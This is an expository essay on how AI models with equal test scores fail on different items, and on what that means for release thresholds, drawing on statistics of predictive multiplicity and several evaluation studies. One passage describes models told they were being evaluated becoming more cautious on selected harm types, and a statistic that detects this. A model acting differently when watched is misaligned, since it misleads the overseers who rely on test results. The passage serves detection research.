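# Disagreement between equally scored AI models on individual test items, and what it means for release thresholds

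## What a score leaves out, and what a release threshold does with it

Developers measure how capable or safe an AI model is by giving it a fixed set of questions, requests or tasks and counting how often it fails. They usually summarize the count as a single score, which customers use to choose between models and developers use to decide whether to release one. But two models with the same score may fail on quite different items, and the score alone doesn't show the difference.

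Take an invented case. A developer has a safety test of 1,000 harmful requests (for help with a poison, say, or with an email that tricks people out of their passwords). It will release a model only if the model gives unsafe replies to at most 50 of them. Models A and B each give exactly 50, so both pass. Only 20 requests appear on both lists of failures, though. Sorting all 1,000 requests by what each model did gives a table with four cells:

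| | B replies safely | B replies unsafely | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A replies safely** | 920 | 30 | 950 |
| **A replies unsafely** | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| **Total** | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The scores show only the totals at the edge of the table, which are the same for A and B. They leave out the 60 requests on which one model replied safely and the other did not. A developer that replaced A with B would remove 30 unsafe replies and introduce 30 new ones, and the score would stay at 50. The test counts every unsafe reply the same. The swap may be harmless, but few people would call it neutral if A's 30 were clumsy scam emails and B's 30 were workable instructions for a poison.

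Each request in the example is an *item*, meaning one question, request or task in a test. A *failure* is an outcome that counts against the model on an item, such as an unsafe reply or a wrong answer. The *failure rate* is the share of items on which a model fails, which is 5% for both models here. This is the *observed* rate, an estimate from 1,000 requests of the *true* rate, which is the share the model would fail in an unlimited supply of similar requests. *Equally scored* models have the same observed failure rate on the same items, or rates within a stated margin. *Outcome disagreement* is the share of items on which one model fails and the other does not. For A and B it is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%.

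### Two ways to count a disagreement

Some tests, such as multiple-choice ones, allow a finer comparison using *answer disagreement*, the share of items on which two models give different answers. Suppose a question asks which planet has the shortest day and offers Earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. The right answer is Jupiter, but model A picks Saturn and model B picks Mars. Because both are wrong, the question doesn't add to their outcome disagreement, but it does add to their answer disagreement. It would add to neither if both models had picked Saturn, and to both if A had picked Jupiter and B had picked Saturn.

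As long as each question has one right answer, the two measures stand in a simple relation. Whenever only one model is right the answers must differ, so every outcome disagreement is also an answer disagreement. The shared failures supply the rest:

answer disagreement = outcome disagreement + (share of items that both fail) × (share of those on which the wrong answers differ)

How much the last term adds depends on how often two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the wrong options. If the invented results in the table above came from a quiz of that kind, and A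 and B matched that average, they would give the same wrong answer on 12 of their 20 shared failures and different ones on the other 8. Answer disagreement would then be 68 in 1,000, against an outcome disagreement of 60. The gap is small only because A and B share few failures. On a hard quiz with 400 shared failures, the same 60% rate would leave 160 items with different wrong answers, all of which would add to answer disagreement.

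Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two models that get every item wrong count as perfectly consistent under a measure that records only right and wrong, even if their wrong answers always differ. Such models have an outcome disagreement of zero and an answer disagreement of 100%, the largest possible gap between the two measures.

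Some published percentages measure outcome disagreement and others measure how often two models' answers differ, but both are often called "disagreement". The "flips" that Goel and colleagues list among existing measures are outcome disagreement. In the preprint *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) count every question on which two models gave different answers, including those both got wrong, so their percentages are upper limits on outcome disagreement and can be well above it.

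Outcome disagreement is the natural choice for a release decision, since a threshold is a limit on failures. It also suits free text better, because it doesn't count two refusals as different just because their wording differs. Answer disagreement can be measured without an answer key, and it matters to people who work with the answers themselves, such as the social scientists in Yang and Wang's paper who have models label their data.

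### From a score to a verdict

A *release threshold* is the score on one test that a model must reach, or must stay below, before its developer releases it. Developers usually have more than one model to judge. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026), a preprint, describes a setting in which one round of training produces hundreds of checkpoints (saved states of the model) and a review has to pick out those fit for use, often with a fixed set of automated tests. Each checkpoint or finished model under review is a *candidate*. The *release gate* is the whole decision rule, which consists of the tests, their thresholds and how many tests a candidate must pass.

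Pollanen describes the usual verdict of one test as a thresholded average over many items. Averaging discards which items the candidate failed, and comparing the average with the threshold discards how far apart the two are. This can lead to odd decisions. Suppose model C fails on the same 50 requests as A and on one more. The developer releases A and rejects C, although they disagree on only one request in 1,000. The developer also releases B, which disagrees with A on 60 requests.

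Thresholds are still reasonable, because a developer with hundreds of candidates needs a rule for choosing among them. But passing the test is not the same as being fit for release. Pollanen makes this distinction, treating each test as an imperfect detector of whether a candidate meets the requirement for deployment. A threshold can therefore clear a candidate that falls short or reject one that would have served well. A and B have the same score and the same verdict, but one could meet the developer's real requirement while the other does not.

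A threshold can also be either a minimum or a maximum. The limit of 50 unsafe replies sets a maximum failure rate, as safety tests generally do. The workshop paper *Embracing Ambiguity* (Long, 2026) describes the common procedure, in which evaluators fix a few settings of the model, generate a few replies to each prompt, average the harm scores, and pass the model if the average is below a threshold. Long objects that the average can stay low even when the worst replies are very bad, and that other settings of the same model may have the same average but much worse extremes.

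A test for dangerous capability works the other way round. It measures whether a model can do something its developer does not want to make available to everyone, such as breaking into a computer network, and the threshold is a maximum *success* rate. Suppose the test has 200 break-in tasks and the developer will release a model without extra safeguards only if it completes at most 20. Outcome disagreement is unaffected, because an item on which one model succeeds and the other fails is a disagreement whichever result is unwelcome. Two models that each complete 20 tasks both pass, but if the two sets of tasks do not overlap, a person with access to both models can get 40 done.

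The direction of the threshold changes which testing mistakes are dangerous. The main worry on a safety test is overlooking an unsafe reply, while on a capability test it is underrating the model. An evaluator who writes poor instructions or allows too few attempts will record failures on tasks the model could have completed, and the model will then qualify for release because its success rate is low.

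### Where the idea comes from

Statisticians encountered this problem long before language models existed. Breiman (2001) named it the *Rashomon effect*, after Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. His simplest example is a regression that may use any five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 such sets, and usually many of the resulting equations fit the data within 1% of the best. The three equations he prints share only one variable, which appears in two of them. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data from different random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

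Breiman was troubled that each equation gives its own account of which variables matter, and that good fit cannot show which account to believe. Two such equations can still make the same prediction for every case. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020; preprint 2019) considers models whose predictions differ as well. It defines *predictive multiplicity* as the existence of competing models that perform almost equally well but give conflicting predictions. Its smallest example has 100 data points in four groups of 25, and four classifiers, each wrong on a different group. All four are 75% accurate, no classifier of the same simple type does better, and any two of them disagree on 50 points.

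They proposed two measures. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that could change if a developer swapped its model for one competitor. *Ambiguity* is the share of cases for which at least one competitor gives a conflicting prediction. In the small example, discrepancy is 50% and ambiguity is 100%, because every point is misclassified by at least one of the models. In a well-known real dataset on reoffending, switching from the best model to a competitor only 1% less accurate changed the prediction for over 17% of people, and the choice of model affected the predictions for 44%.

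Such measures are computed over what is now usually called the *Rashomon set*, which contains all models whose performance is within a chosen tolerance of the best one. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, traces the name to work by Fisher and colleagues in 2019. Its use has since spread, and *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) treats predictive multiplicity as one of several aspects of the Rashomon effect, along with the number of near-optimal models and the different evidence they use to make the same prediction.

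A third term, *underspecification*, comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source as the training data that the developer set aside for testing. The researchers used procedures close to those in real products for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records. They trained several copies of each model, usually differing only in their random starting point, and checked that the copies scored about the same. Then they gave the copies "stress tests", such as pixelated photographs or images from another type of camera. Scores varied much more on these tests, sometimes by an order of magnitude. D'Amour noticed only after the project was over that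 Breiman's 100 small networks had been an early version of the same experiment.

This last result is more uncomfortable for anyone judging a release, because the copies in the stress tests behaved differently on inputs that the ordinary test did not contain. A developer with item-by-item results can count conflicts on the data at hand, as Marx and colleagues did. But even if A and B had failed on exactly the same 50 requests, with an outcome disagreement of zero, they might still behave differently on other kinds of requests.

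### General-purpose models from different developers

All this work concerns models trained for one prediction task. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, observe that much of the formal research also fixes the type of model, the training data or both. Their own definition drops those restrictions. Under it, two models exhibit multiplicity if they differ by no more than a stated amount on every chosen measure of performance but by more than a stated amount on some measure of behaviour. A and B qualify, whether or not the same company made both, because their failure rates are equal and their outcomes differ on 6% of items.

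The same terms apply to language models, but some of the guarantees do not. Marx and colleagues could compute discrepancy and ambiguity exactly because a program can search through every competing classifier when the classifiers are simple enough. Ganesh and colleagues note that training several models for comparison is often infeasible at the scale of language models. People can still compare existing models, but the largest disagreement among five of them is only a lower limit on the largest disagreement among all possible competitors, and perhaps far below it.

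A general-purpose model's score is also a weaker guide to future performance than a classifier's. When a developer tests a skin-cancer classifier on held-out images, the score estimates its average performance on future images from the same source. A general-purpose model has no single source of inputs. A test set of 1,000 harmful requests is not a random sample of the model's training text, and what users will type differs from both. The model's output is also text, so a person or a program has to decide whether a reply is a failure, and the same model can reply differently when asked twice. Long even treats a single model under different settings as a Rashomon set, in which many settings tie on average harm.

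Kim and colleagues compared over 350 models and found that those from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, share more of their wrong answers. They also found that the more accurate two models are, the more their wrong answers coincide, even when company and architecture differ. In one pair, a Google model and one from the company Writer both missed about 22% of the questions and chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Which companies made two equally scored models is therefore weak evidence of whether they fail on the same items, and a buyer who wants to know has to compare them item by item.

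## How far models with the same score can disagree

Even before anyone looks at individual items, the score that two models share limits how far they can disagree. Suppose both have failure rate e, and both fail together on a share j of the items. Model A then fails alone on a share e − j and model B fails alone on an equal share. Together these make up the outcome disagreement:

outcome disagreement = 2(e − j)

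On the invented safety test, e is 5% and j is 2%, so the formula gives 2 × (5% − 2%) = 6%, which matches the 60 requests counted from the table.

If the models fail on exactly the same items, j equals e and disagreement is zero. If they have no failure in common, j is zero and disagreement reaches its maximum of 2e, which for A and B is 10%. (This holds for failure rates up to 50%. Beyond that the two lists of failures have to overlap, and the maximum is 2(1 − e).)

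The usual baseline between these extremes is independence, meaning that A failing an item makes B neither more nor less likely to fail it. B then fails 5% of the items A fails, the same rate as on all other items. The expected fraction of items that both models fail is e × e, and the expected disagreement is 2e(1 − e). For A and B, independence would give 9.5% disagreement and an average of 2.5 shared failures, but they actually share 20.

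| Failure rate of each model | Largest possible disagreement | Disagreement if failures are independent | Shared failures per 1,000 items if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1.98% | 0.1 |
| 5% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 20% | 18% | 10 |
| 30% | 60% | 42% | 90 |

A good score limits disagreement. If two models each fail on 1% of items, a developer can swap one for the other and at least 98% of the outcomes on the test will stay the same. But the developer runs a safety test to find failures, and the two models may have none in common. Each fails on 10 items per 1,000, and all 10 may be different. So it helps to report, alongside the disagreement, the share of one model's failures that the other avoids. This share is the disagreement divided by 2e, and for A and B it is 60%.

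The table also shows that at low failure rates, models that fail independently disagree at nearly the maximum possible rate, because rare failures seldom coincide by chance. Two models that each fail on 1% of items and disagree on nearly 2% may therefore have no particular tendency to fail on different items.

Marx and colleagues prove a version of the upper limit for models whose scores are nearly equal. When two models disagree in a yes-or-no task, one of them must be wrong, so they cannot disagree on more items than their combined number of failures. If the better model fails on a share e of the items and the other on at most ε more, they disagree on at most 2e + ε. They must also disagree on at least as many items as the difference between their numbers of failures. A model with 60 unsafe replies therefore disagrees with A, which has 50, on at least 10 requests and at most 110.

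The four small classifiers in the previous section, each wrong on its own quarter of the data, reach the upper limit of 50% disagreement. Real models can disagree much less than their limit allows. In the reoffending data that Marx and colleagues used, the best linear classifier (one that adds up weighted facts about a person and compares the total with a cutoff) was wrong on 32.7% of cases. The formula allows a competitor one percentage point less accurate to disagree with it on up to 66.4% of cases. The largest disagreement they found was only 17%, the discrepancy already reported. All the competitors were linear classifiers using the same 18 facts about each person, so their predictions could differ much less than the formula allows.

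### Disagreement as a correlation

A disagreement of 6% means different things at different scores. A and B each fail on 5% of items, so at 6% disagreement they share two fifths of their failures. If they each failed on 30%, the same disagreement would mean they shared nine tenths. Comparing pairs of models across easy and hard tests therefore requires a measure that accounts for the failure rate, such as the correlation between the two models' failures.

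To get it, write each failure as 1 and each success as 0. The correlation is the amount by which shared failures exceed the independence baseline, divided by the largest excess possible at that score. Substituting the formula for disagreement, D, gives a shortcut:

correlation = (j − e²) / (e − e²) = 1 − D / (2e(1 − e))

For A and B this is 1 − 6/9.5, or 0.37. For the pair that fails on 30% and disagrees on 6%, it is 1 − 6/42, or 0.86.

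A correlation of 1 means the models fail on the same items, and 0 means their failures are independent. A negative value means they share fewer failures than chance would produce. At a failure rate of e, the lowest possible value is −e/(1 − e), which is −0.43 at 30% but only −0.05 at 5%. So on a test like the invented one, two models' failures are about as different as they can be when the correlation is near zero.

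A positive correlation doesn't necessarily mean that two models are unusually alike, because the independence baseline treats all items as equally hard. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 requests are hard, and each model has a 45% chance of failing on any one of them. Each model fails on only five of the other 900. Even if A and B fail independently within each group, they will both fail on about 20 of the hard requests (45% of 45% of 100), which is the whole overlap in the invented example. The correlation of 0.37 could therefore come entirely from the mix of easy and hard requests, with no other resemblance between the models. To find out whether A and B are unusually alike, an evaluator would have to compare their overlap with that of other models on the same requests.

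### More than two models

There are several ways to summarize disagreement among models with about the same score. Two measures from Marx and colleagues, ambiguity and discrepancy, both compare a reference model with a set of competitors. Marx and colleagues used the most accurate model as the reference and included slightly less accurate ones as competitors, since a model that scores slightly lower on the available data may perform better in use. In the preprint *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) apply these ideas to language models fine-tuned for classification and accept any reference model that performs satisfactorily. That suits a release decision better, because the obvious reference is the model already in service.

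Ambiguity is the number of test items on which at least one competitor's outcome differs from the reference model's. Discrepancy is the largest number of items on which any single competitor differs from the reference. A third measure, *mean pairwise disagreement*, averages outcome disagreement over all pairs of models, so it needs no reference.

The table below gives invented results for four models on six items. Each model fails twice, so all four have the same score.

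| Item | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| 2 | fails | passes | passes | fails |
| 3 | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| 4 | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| 5 | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| 6 | passes | passes | passes | passes |

With P as the reference, Q differs on items 2 and 3, R on items 2 and 4, and S on items 1 and 5. Each competitor differs from P on two items, so discrepancy is 2/6, or 33%. At least one competitor differs from P on every item except the last, so ambiguity is 5/6, or 83%. Four of the six pairs of models disagree on two items each, and the other two pairs (Q and S, R and S) disagree on four each. The mean pairwise disagreement is therefore 16/6 items out of six, or 44%.

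With Q as the reference, discrepancy doubles to 67%, because Q and S have no failures in common. Ambiguity stays at 83%, because whichever model is the reference, some other model contradicts it on the items where the models disagree, and only on those. Since discrepancy depends on the reference model, a reported discrepancy means little unless the report also names that model.

A fifth model, T, fails on items 1 and 6. It has the same score as the other four, but they all pass item 6, so adding T raises ambiguity to 100%. Adding a model can never lower ambiguity, because one contradiction is enough to make an item count, however many models are added later. Discrepancy cannot fall either, because it is a maximum, and here it stays at 33% with P as the reference. Mean pairwise disagreement can rise or fall, and T lowers it slightly, to 43%.

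Ambiguity figures from sets of models of different sizes are therefore not comparable. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, give an extreme case with 1,000 items and models that may each get one item wrong. A rich enough family of models contains one that fails only on the first item, another that fails only on the second, and so on. Ambiguity is then 100%, although every model is 99.9% accurate and no two disagree on more than 0.2% of items. Similarly, 20 models with 50 unsafe replies each could together make all 1,000 requests in the safety test ambiguous.

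The amount of disagreement found also depends on how researchers search for competing models. For each person in the reoffending data, Marx and colleagues had a program look for the most accurate linear classifier that reversed the best model's prediction for that person. If this classifier was still within 1% of the best, the person counted towards ambiguity. This produced the ambiguity of 44% reported in the previous section. They then tried a method that needed less computation, fitting 1,100 classifiers by a standard technique at different settings, and found an ambiguity of only 10%, and a discrepancy of 7% instead of 17%. They conclude that this kind of method can reveal conflicting models but should never be used to prove that there are none.

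In eight datasets on reoffending and failure to appear in court, Marx and colleagues found that between 4% and 53% of people received conflicting predictions from models within 1% of the best. In data on rearrest for violent crime, this happened to 72.9% of African-American defendants and 37.2% of white defendants. These figures measure ambiguity, the share of people whose prediction would be reversed by at least one near-best model, but no single model need reverse them all. The models were also weak, as the best one was wrong on 37.7% of cases in data that the researchers had balanced so that a coin toss would be wrong on half. The percentages come from simple models from 2020 and are a poor guide to what to expect from a language model. The more useful finding is the gap between the groups, which an overall figure would have hidden.

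None of the three measures counts failures that every model shares. If P, Q, R and S had all failed on item 6, the figures would have been the same. Banerjee and colleagues make this point about systems that send a case to a human expert only when models give unstable predictions. If the models all agree on a wrong answer, no expert checks the case.

### Models that give probabilities

Many classifiers give a probability, such as a 70% chance that a person will reoffend, which the developer turns into a yes or a no using a 50% cutoff. The cutoff can exaggerate disagreement. In an example from Hsu and Calmon, one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.49 and another gives it 0.51, so they make opposite predictions from almost identical estimates. The cutoff can also hide disagreement. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) shows two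 models with nearly equal performance that make the same yes-or-no prediction in every case, even though for one case the first gives a risk of 9.3% and the second 40.0%.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues deal with this by letting the user decide how large a difference counts as a conflict. The case above is a conflict if the limit is 20 percentage points, but not if it is 35. They then define ambiguity and discrepancy as before. They also interpret ambiguity as the share of cases that would be left without a prediction if the user withheld every prediction that at least one competing model contradicts.

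*Rashomon capacity*, the measure that Hsu and Calmon propose, does without a limit. It describes one item at a time, using the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on that the models give to the possible answers. The calculation looks for a compromise distribution q that lies as close as possible to all of them on average. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The average depends on how much weight w each model gets, so the definition takes the weights that make the spread largest:

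Rashomon capacity = 2^C, where C = max over w of [min over q of Σ wᵢ × KL(pᵢ ‖ q)], with logarithms to base 2

The result is 1 if all models give the same probabilities. It equals the number of possible answers if, for each answer, some model is certain of it. One can read it loosely as the number of answers still in contention. Working it out for the two pairs above, and for a third pair of models that Hsu and Calmon use as an illustration, gives these values:

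| Probability of "yes" from the two models | Capacity from the probabilities | Capacity after a cut at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 49% and 51% | 1.0002 | 2 |
| 9.3% and 40.0% | 1.07 | 1 |
| 10% and 85% | 1.37 | 2 |

Hsu and Calmon warn that capacity can look small even where the probabilities differ a lot, as it does in the middle row. They recommend reporting capacity before and after the cut.

For pass-or-fail outcomes, capacity gives no information beyond ambiguity, because it is 2 on each of the 60 requests where A and B differ and 1 on the other 940. It does add information when an evaluator has each model's probability of failure on each request, for instance from giving the model the same request many times.

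As with ambiguity, adding a model never lowers capacity, so any incomplete search gives an underestimate. But the search for a single item can be short, because Hsu and Calmon prove that a set of models no larger than the number of possible answers always determines the item's capacity. They trained 1,000 small neural networks on reoffending data, varying only the random starting point, and kept those that scored almost as well as the best. For one 49-year-old defendant, these networks gave scores from 0.27 to 0.89. The two networks at the ends of that range determine that person's capacity, about 1.24, regardless of how many others lie between them.

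## How much equally scored models disagree in practice

A shared score leaves room for anything from no disagreement to twice the failure rate, so only item-by-item results can show where real models fall in that range. For multiple-choice tests, Yang and Wang give such results in their preprint. They compared language models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 disciplines, and on GPQA, which has 448 expert-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The models' answers came from the creators of MMLU-Pro and from HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models on the same tests. For each pair of models, Yang and Wang worked out the share of questions on which the two gave different answers:

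| Pairs compared | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 16–76% | 17–70% |
| Pairs with comparable accuracy | 16–66% | 17–65% |
| Pairs with both models above 60% accuracy | 16–38% | 17–32% |

Even the two most similar models gave different answers to about one question in six. The highest rate of disagreement falls as the models improve, partly because two models that both answer a question correctly must give the same answer.

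These figures overstate how much two models with the same score differ in which items they get right. The models above 60% accuracy have a range of scores, so some of the disagreement comes from differences in score. The figures also include cases where both models are wrong but give different answers.

Answer disagreement can be roughly converted to outcome disagreement. Suppose two models each get 700 of 1,000 questions right and give different answers to 270, the middle of the MMLU-Pro range. Kim and colleagues, in a second dataset described below, found that two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time. At that rate, both models would be wrong on about 232 questions and give different wrong answers to 135 of them. On the other 135 questions where their answers differ, one model would be right and the other wrong, an outcome disagreement of 13.5%. The models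 would differ in which 700 questions they get right, as Yang and Wang write of models that get seven in ten right, but they would have about 632 of those questions in common.

### Whether fixed prompts rule out noise

Yang and Wang argue that the disagreement is "not random noise", because every model received fixed prompts and used deterministic decoding. Deterministic decoding always picks the next word the model rates most probable, instead of choosing at random among several likely ones, so the same model should give the same answer to the same question every time.

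But a repeatable answer can still depend on accidents of wording. Suppose two models are each equally likely to pick either of two options on the same 200 questions, and small features of the wording determine each model's pick independently. With one fixed wording, each model gives the same answer every time, and the two differ on about 100 questions. If someone rewords all 200, the models will again differ on about 100, but only about 50 of those will be the same questions as before. Testing with one fixed prompt cannot distinguish these disagreements from those in which one model reliably does better than the other. Yang and Wang themselves recommend that evaluators check whether a model's behaviour stays the same under small changes.

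The other half of their paper, on researchers who use language models to label data, gives better evidence of systematic differences. Random labelling errors usually weaken a measured effect, while errors that depend on the subject matter can push it either way. Yang and Wang show this with 10,000 simulated patients, some of whom received a new antibiotic. The drug's true effect on the risk of a bad reaction is 1.0 on their scale.

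| Simulated labeller | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions in treated patients, 1% in others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions in treated patients, 30% in others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The two labellers with nearly equal accuracy give the worst estimates. One makes the drug look safer than it is, and the other makes it look more dangerous.

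Yang and Wang then tested real models on a published trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils in 30 American elementary schools. In the original trial, trained people graded the pupils' essays, and the estimated effect size was 0.44. Yang and Wang had eight language models grade the same essays by the same rubric and kept the rest of the analysis unchanged. The estimated effect ranged from 0.19 with Olmo-3-7B as the grader to 0.35 with Gemma-3-27B, which is 84% higher. All eight estimates were positive and statistically significant, so the choice of model would not have changed the conclusion that the programme worked. All eight were also lower than the estimate from human grades, so the models shared an error in addition to differing from one another.

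How well a model agreed with the human graders did not predict how close its estimate was. Gpt-oss-120B's grades correlated most strongly with the human ones, at 0.73, but gave a fairly small effect. Gemma-3-27B's estimate was the closest of the eight, although its grades had a correlation of only 0.65.

In a second reanalysis, the choice of model changed the direction of the result. The original researchers had found that Russian state television was more likely to mention Russian officials in good economic news than in bad. Two of the eight models Yang and Wang used to label the news gave the opposite result. One of the two, Gemma-3-27B, disagreed on half of the news fragments with Gpt-oss-120B, which reproduced the original finding. Errors unrelated to the content would tend to shrink the effect towards zero, so a reversal suggests that some models' errors depended on whether the news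 was good or bad. Yang and Wang describe the models as high-performing but do not report matching them on a score, so some of the disagreement may come from differences in quality.

### Safety tests

Unsafe replies on safety tests are usually much rarer than wrong answers on a hard quiz. In the preprint *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Just over half of the prompts were labelled malicious, either as direct requests for harmful help or as attempts to override a model's instructions. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judged whether each reply complied with a malicious intent and marked 1,535 replies (3.66%) as unsafe.

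Those unsafe replies came from only 509 prompts. If each model had failed independently on 3.66% of the prompts, at least one model would have failed on about 1,380 of them. If failures could occur only on the malicious prompts, the expected number would still be about 1,250. The models therefore share far more failures than chance would produce, and when any model failed on a prompt, an average of three of the seven did. But all seven failed on only 18 of the 509 prompts, and at least one model replied safely to each of the others.

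As with A and B, a mix of easy and hard items could explain much of the overlap. Suppose that 520 of the prompts were hard, that each model failed independently on 42% of those, and that no model failed on any other prompt. This would give about the right number of unsafe replies and the right number of prompts with at least one. The table compares the reported counts with the two calculations:

| Prompts on which | Reported | Calculated: equal risk on all 6,000 | Calculated: 520 hard prompts |
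|---|---|---|---|
| at least one model failed | 509 | 1,380 | 509 |
| exactly one model failed | 159 | 1,230 | 57 |
| all seven models failed | 18 | 0 | 1 |

Dividing prompts into easy and hard accounts for most of the clustering but predicts too few prompts at both extremes. Some prompts must be hard for nearly every model, and others must be hard for just one model or family. For example, all three Gemma models failed on 43 prompts that the other four models passed. Some of the 159 cases where only one model failed may also be mistakes by the judge, since wrongly marking one safe reply in 400 as unsafe would add about 100 false failures.

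Most of these models are not tied, because their failure rates range from 1.5% to 6.2%. Two pairs come close. Qwen 2.5 14B failed on 1.5% of prompts and Llama 3.1 8B on 1.7%, while Gemma 3 12B failed on 5.1% and Gemma 2 2B on 5.3%. Mishra and colleagues do not report how far each pair's failures overlap, but their totals set limits:

- Qwen 14B and Llama 8B had about 90 and 102 failures. They shared at least the 18 that all seven models shared, so they disagreed on between 12 and 156 prompts, or 0.2% to 2.6%.
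- The two Gemma models had about 306 and 318 failures. They shared at least 61, counting the 43 prompts on which only the Gemma family failed, so they disagreed on between 12 and 502 prompts, or 0.2% to 8.4%.

The models in each pair are nearly interchangeable at one end of these ranges and share only about a fifth of their failures at the other. Mishra and colleagues have published their data, so a developer choosing between two of these models could count the failures they share. The results may not carry over to the strongest current models, because the seven tested have between 2 and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or to longer conversations, because every prompt was a single message.

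### Matched models on eight safety tests

A larger preprint, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), does compare matched models. It uses one reply per item from up to 192 models on eight safety tests, which cover harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and truthfulness. Removing the items on which every model had the same outcome left 5,067.

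Item response theory is a set of statistical methods from educational and psychological testing. It treats each outcome as the result of a test-taker's ability and the item's own properties. For model m and item j, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use the formula

probability of passing = 1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ)))

Here θ is the model's ability, which on a safety test means its tendency to give replies that count as passes. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model passes half the time. Its discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability around that point. The researchers estimated all three separately for each test from the pattern of passes and failures.

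The study then compared 134 models with complete results, which form 8,911 pairs. In 99.5% of pairs, a 40-item test could tell the two models apart on at least one of the eight benchmarks. The remaining 41 pairs are the closest to ties. In 24 of them, both models came from the same company, usually as versions or sizes of one model, and in the other 17 they came from different companies. The models in these 41 pairs still had different outcomes on a median of 1,052 items, or about 21%. No two of the 134 models differed on fewer than 284 items, or 5.6%.

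The lasting disagreement between tied models is probably below 21%. Models with modestly different abilities can tie on a 40-item test, so the matching is loose. Some of the disagreement is also noise from repeated runs and graders. When the researchers collected the same model's replies again, outcomes changed on a median of 2.8% of items in one benchmark and 25% in another.

Much of the pattern persists from run to run, however. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected fresh replies from 16 models offered online, using 500 items selected for the purpose, and matched each set to the stored results it most resembled. They correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models and declined to separate two catalogue entries that seemed to be the same model under two names. Such accurate matching would hardly be possible if disagreements were random on every run, so it supports Yang and Wang's claim of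 systematic differences better than deterministic decoding does. The items were worded the same both times, though, so the experiment cannot show how much of the pattern would remain if they were reworded.

The pattern of failures can also reveal unusual behaviour that hardly changes a score. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones has an improbable pattern for its ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested a statistic that measures this improbability by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When the instruction covered only the type of harm on which the model was weakest, the estimated ability barely changed, but the statistic flagged 90% of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. When the instruction covered every item, the statistic flagged only 35% of runs, because a model that is more cautious throughout looks like an ordinary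 model with a better score.

A tie on an average over several safety tests is even weaker evidence that two models behave alike than a tie on one test. In these data, models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly at answering harmless ones that looked harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A strict model that refuses harmless requests can therefore have the same average as a permissive model that answers harmful ones.

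### Searching for flaws

Overlap can be even smaller when models have to find problems themselves. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported that Echo, a software security firm, had compared Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on the same three open-source software packages. The models raised 121 distinct possible flaws in total. Only one of these appeared in all three models' results, while 100 appeared in just one model's.

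This is weak evidence about equally scored models, because Echo did not match the three on a score and ran each only once. GPT-5.6 Sol also spent about 24 minutes searching, compared with 198 for Claude Mythos. False alarms may explain some of the low overlap, since different models may raise different ones. Echo ran automated tests only on findings rated High or Critical. Of the 55 it tested, 42 passed, but some may be duplicates, and the software's maintainers had not confirmed them. Still, an attacker using one model may find flaws that a company missed when it checked its code with another.

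### Evidence that models fail alike

Other work emphasizes how similar models' mistakes are. Kim and colleagues, who found the 60% rate of shared wrong answers in HELM's data, also analyzed 349 models from HuggingFace, a site where developers share models. This second dataset has 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked at random. Every one of the roughly 60,000 pairs exceeded the random rate.

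Kim and colleagues also fitted equations that relate a pair's agreement to the two models' accuracy and other features. The following figures, calculated from those equations, show high rates of both shared mistakes and disagreement in the same data. They apply to two models from different companies and, for HuggingFace, with different architectures. "More accurate" means both models are one standard deviation above average.

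| Pair of models | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Different answers over all questions |
|---|---|---|
| HELM, average accuracy | 60% | 31% |
| HELM, more accurate | 74% | 14% |
| HuggingFace, average accuracy | 40% | 52% |
| HuggingFace, more accurate | 45% | 45% |

Better models disagree less overall, but even the more accurate pair on HELM gives different answers to one question in seven.

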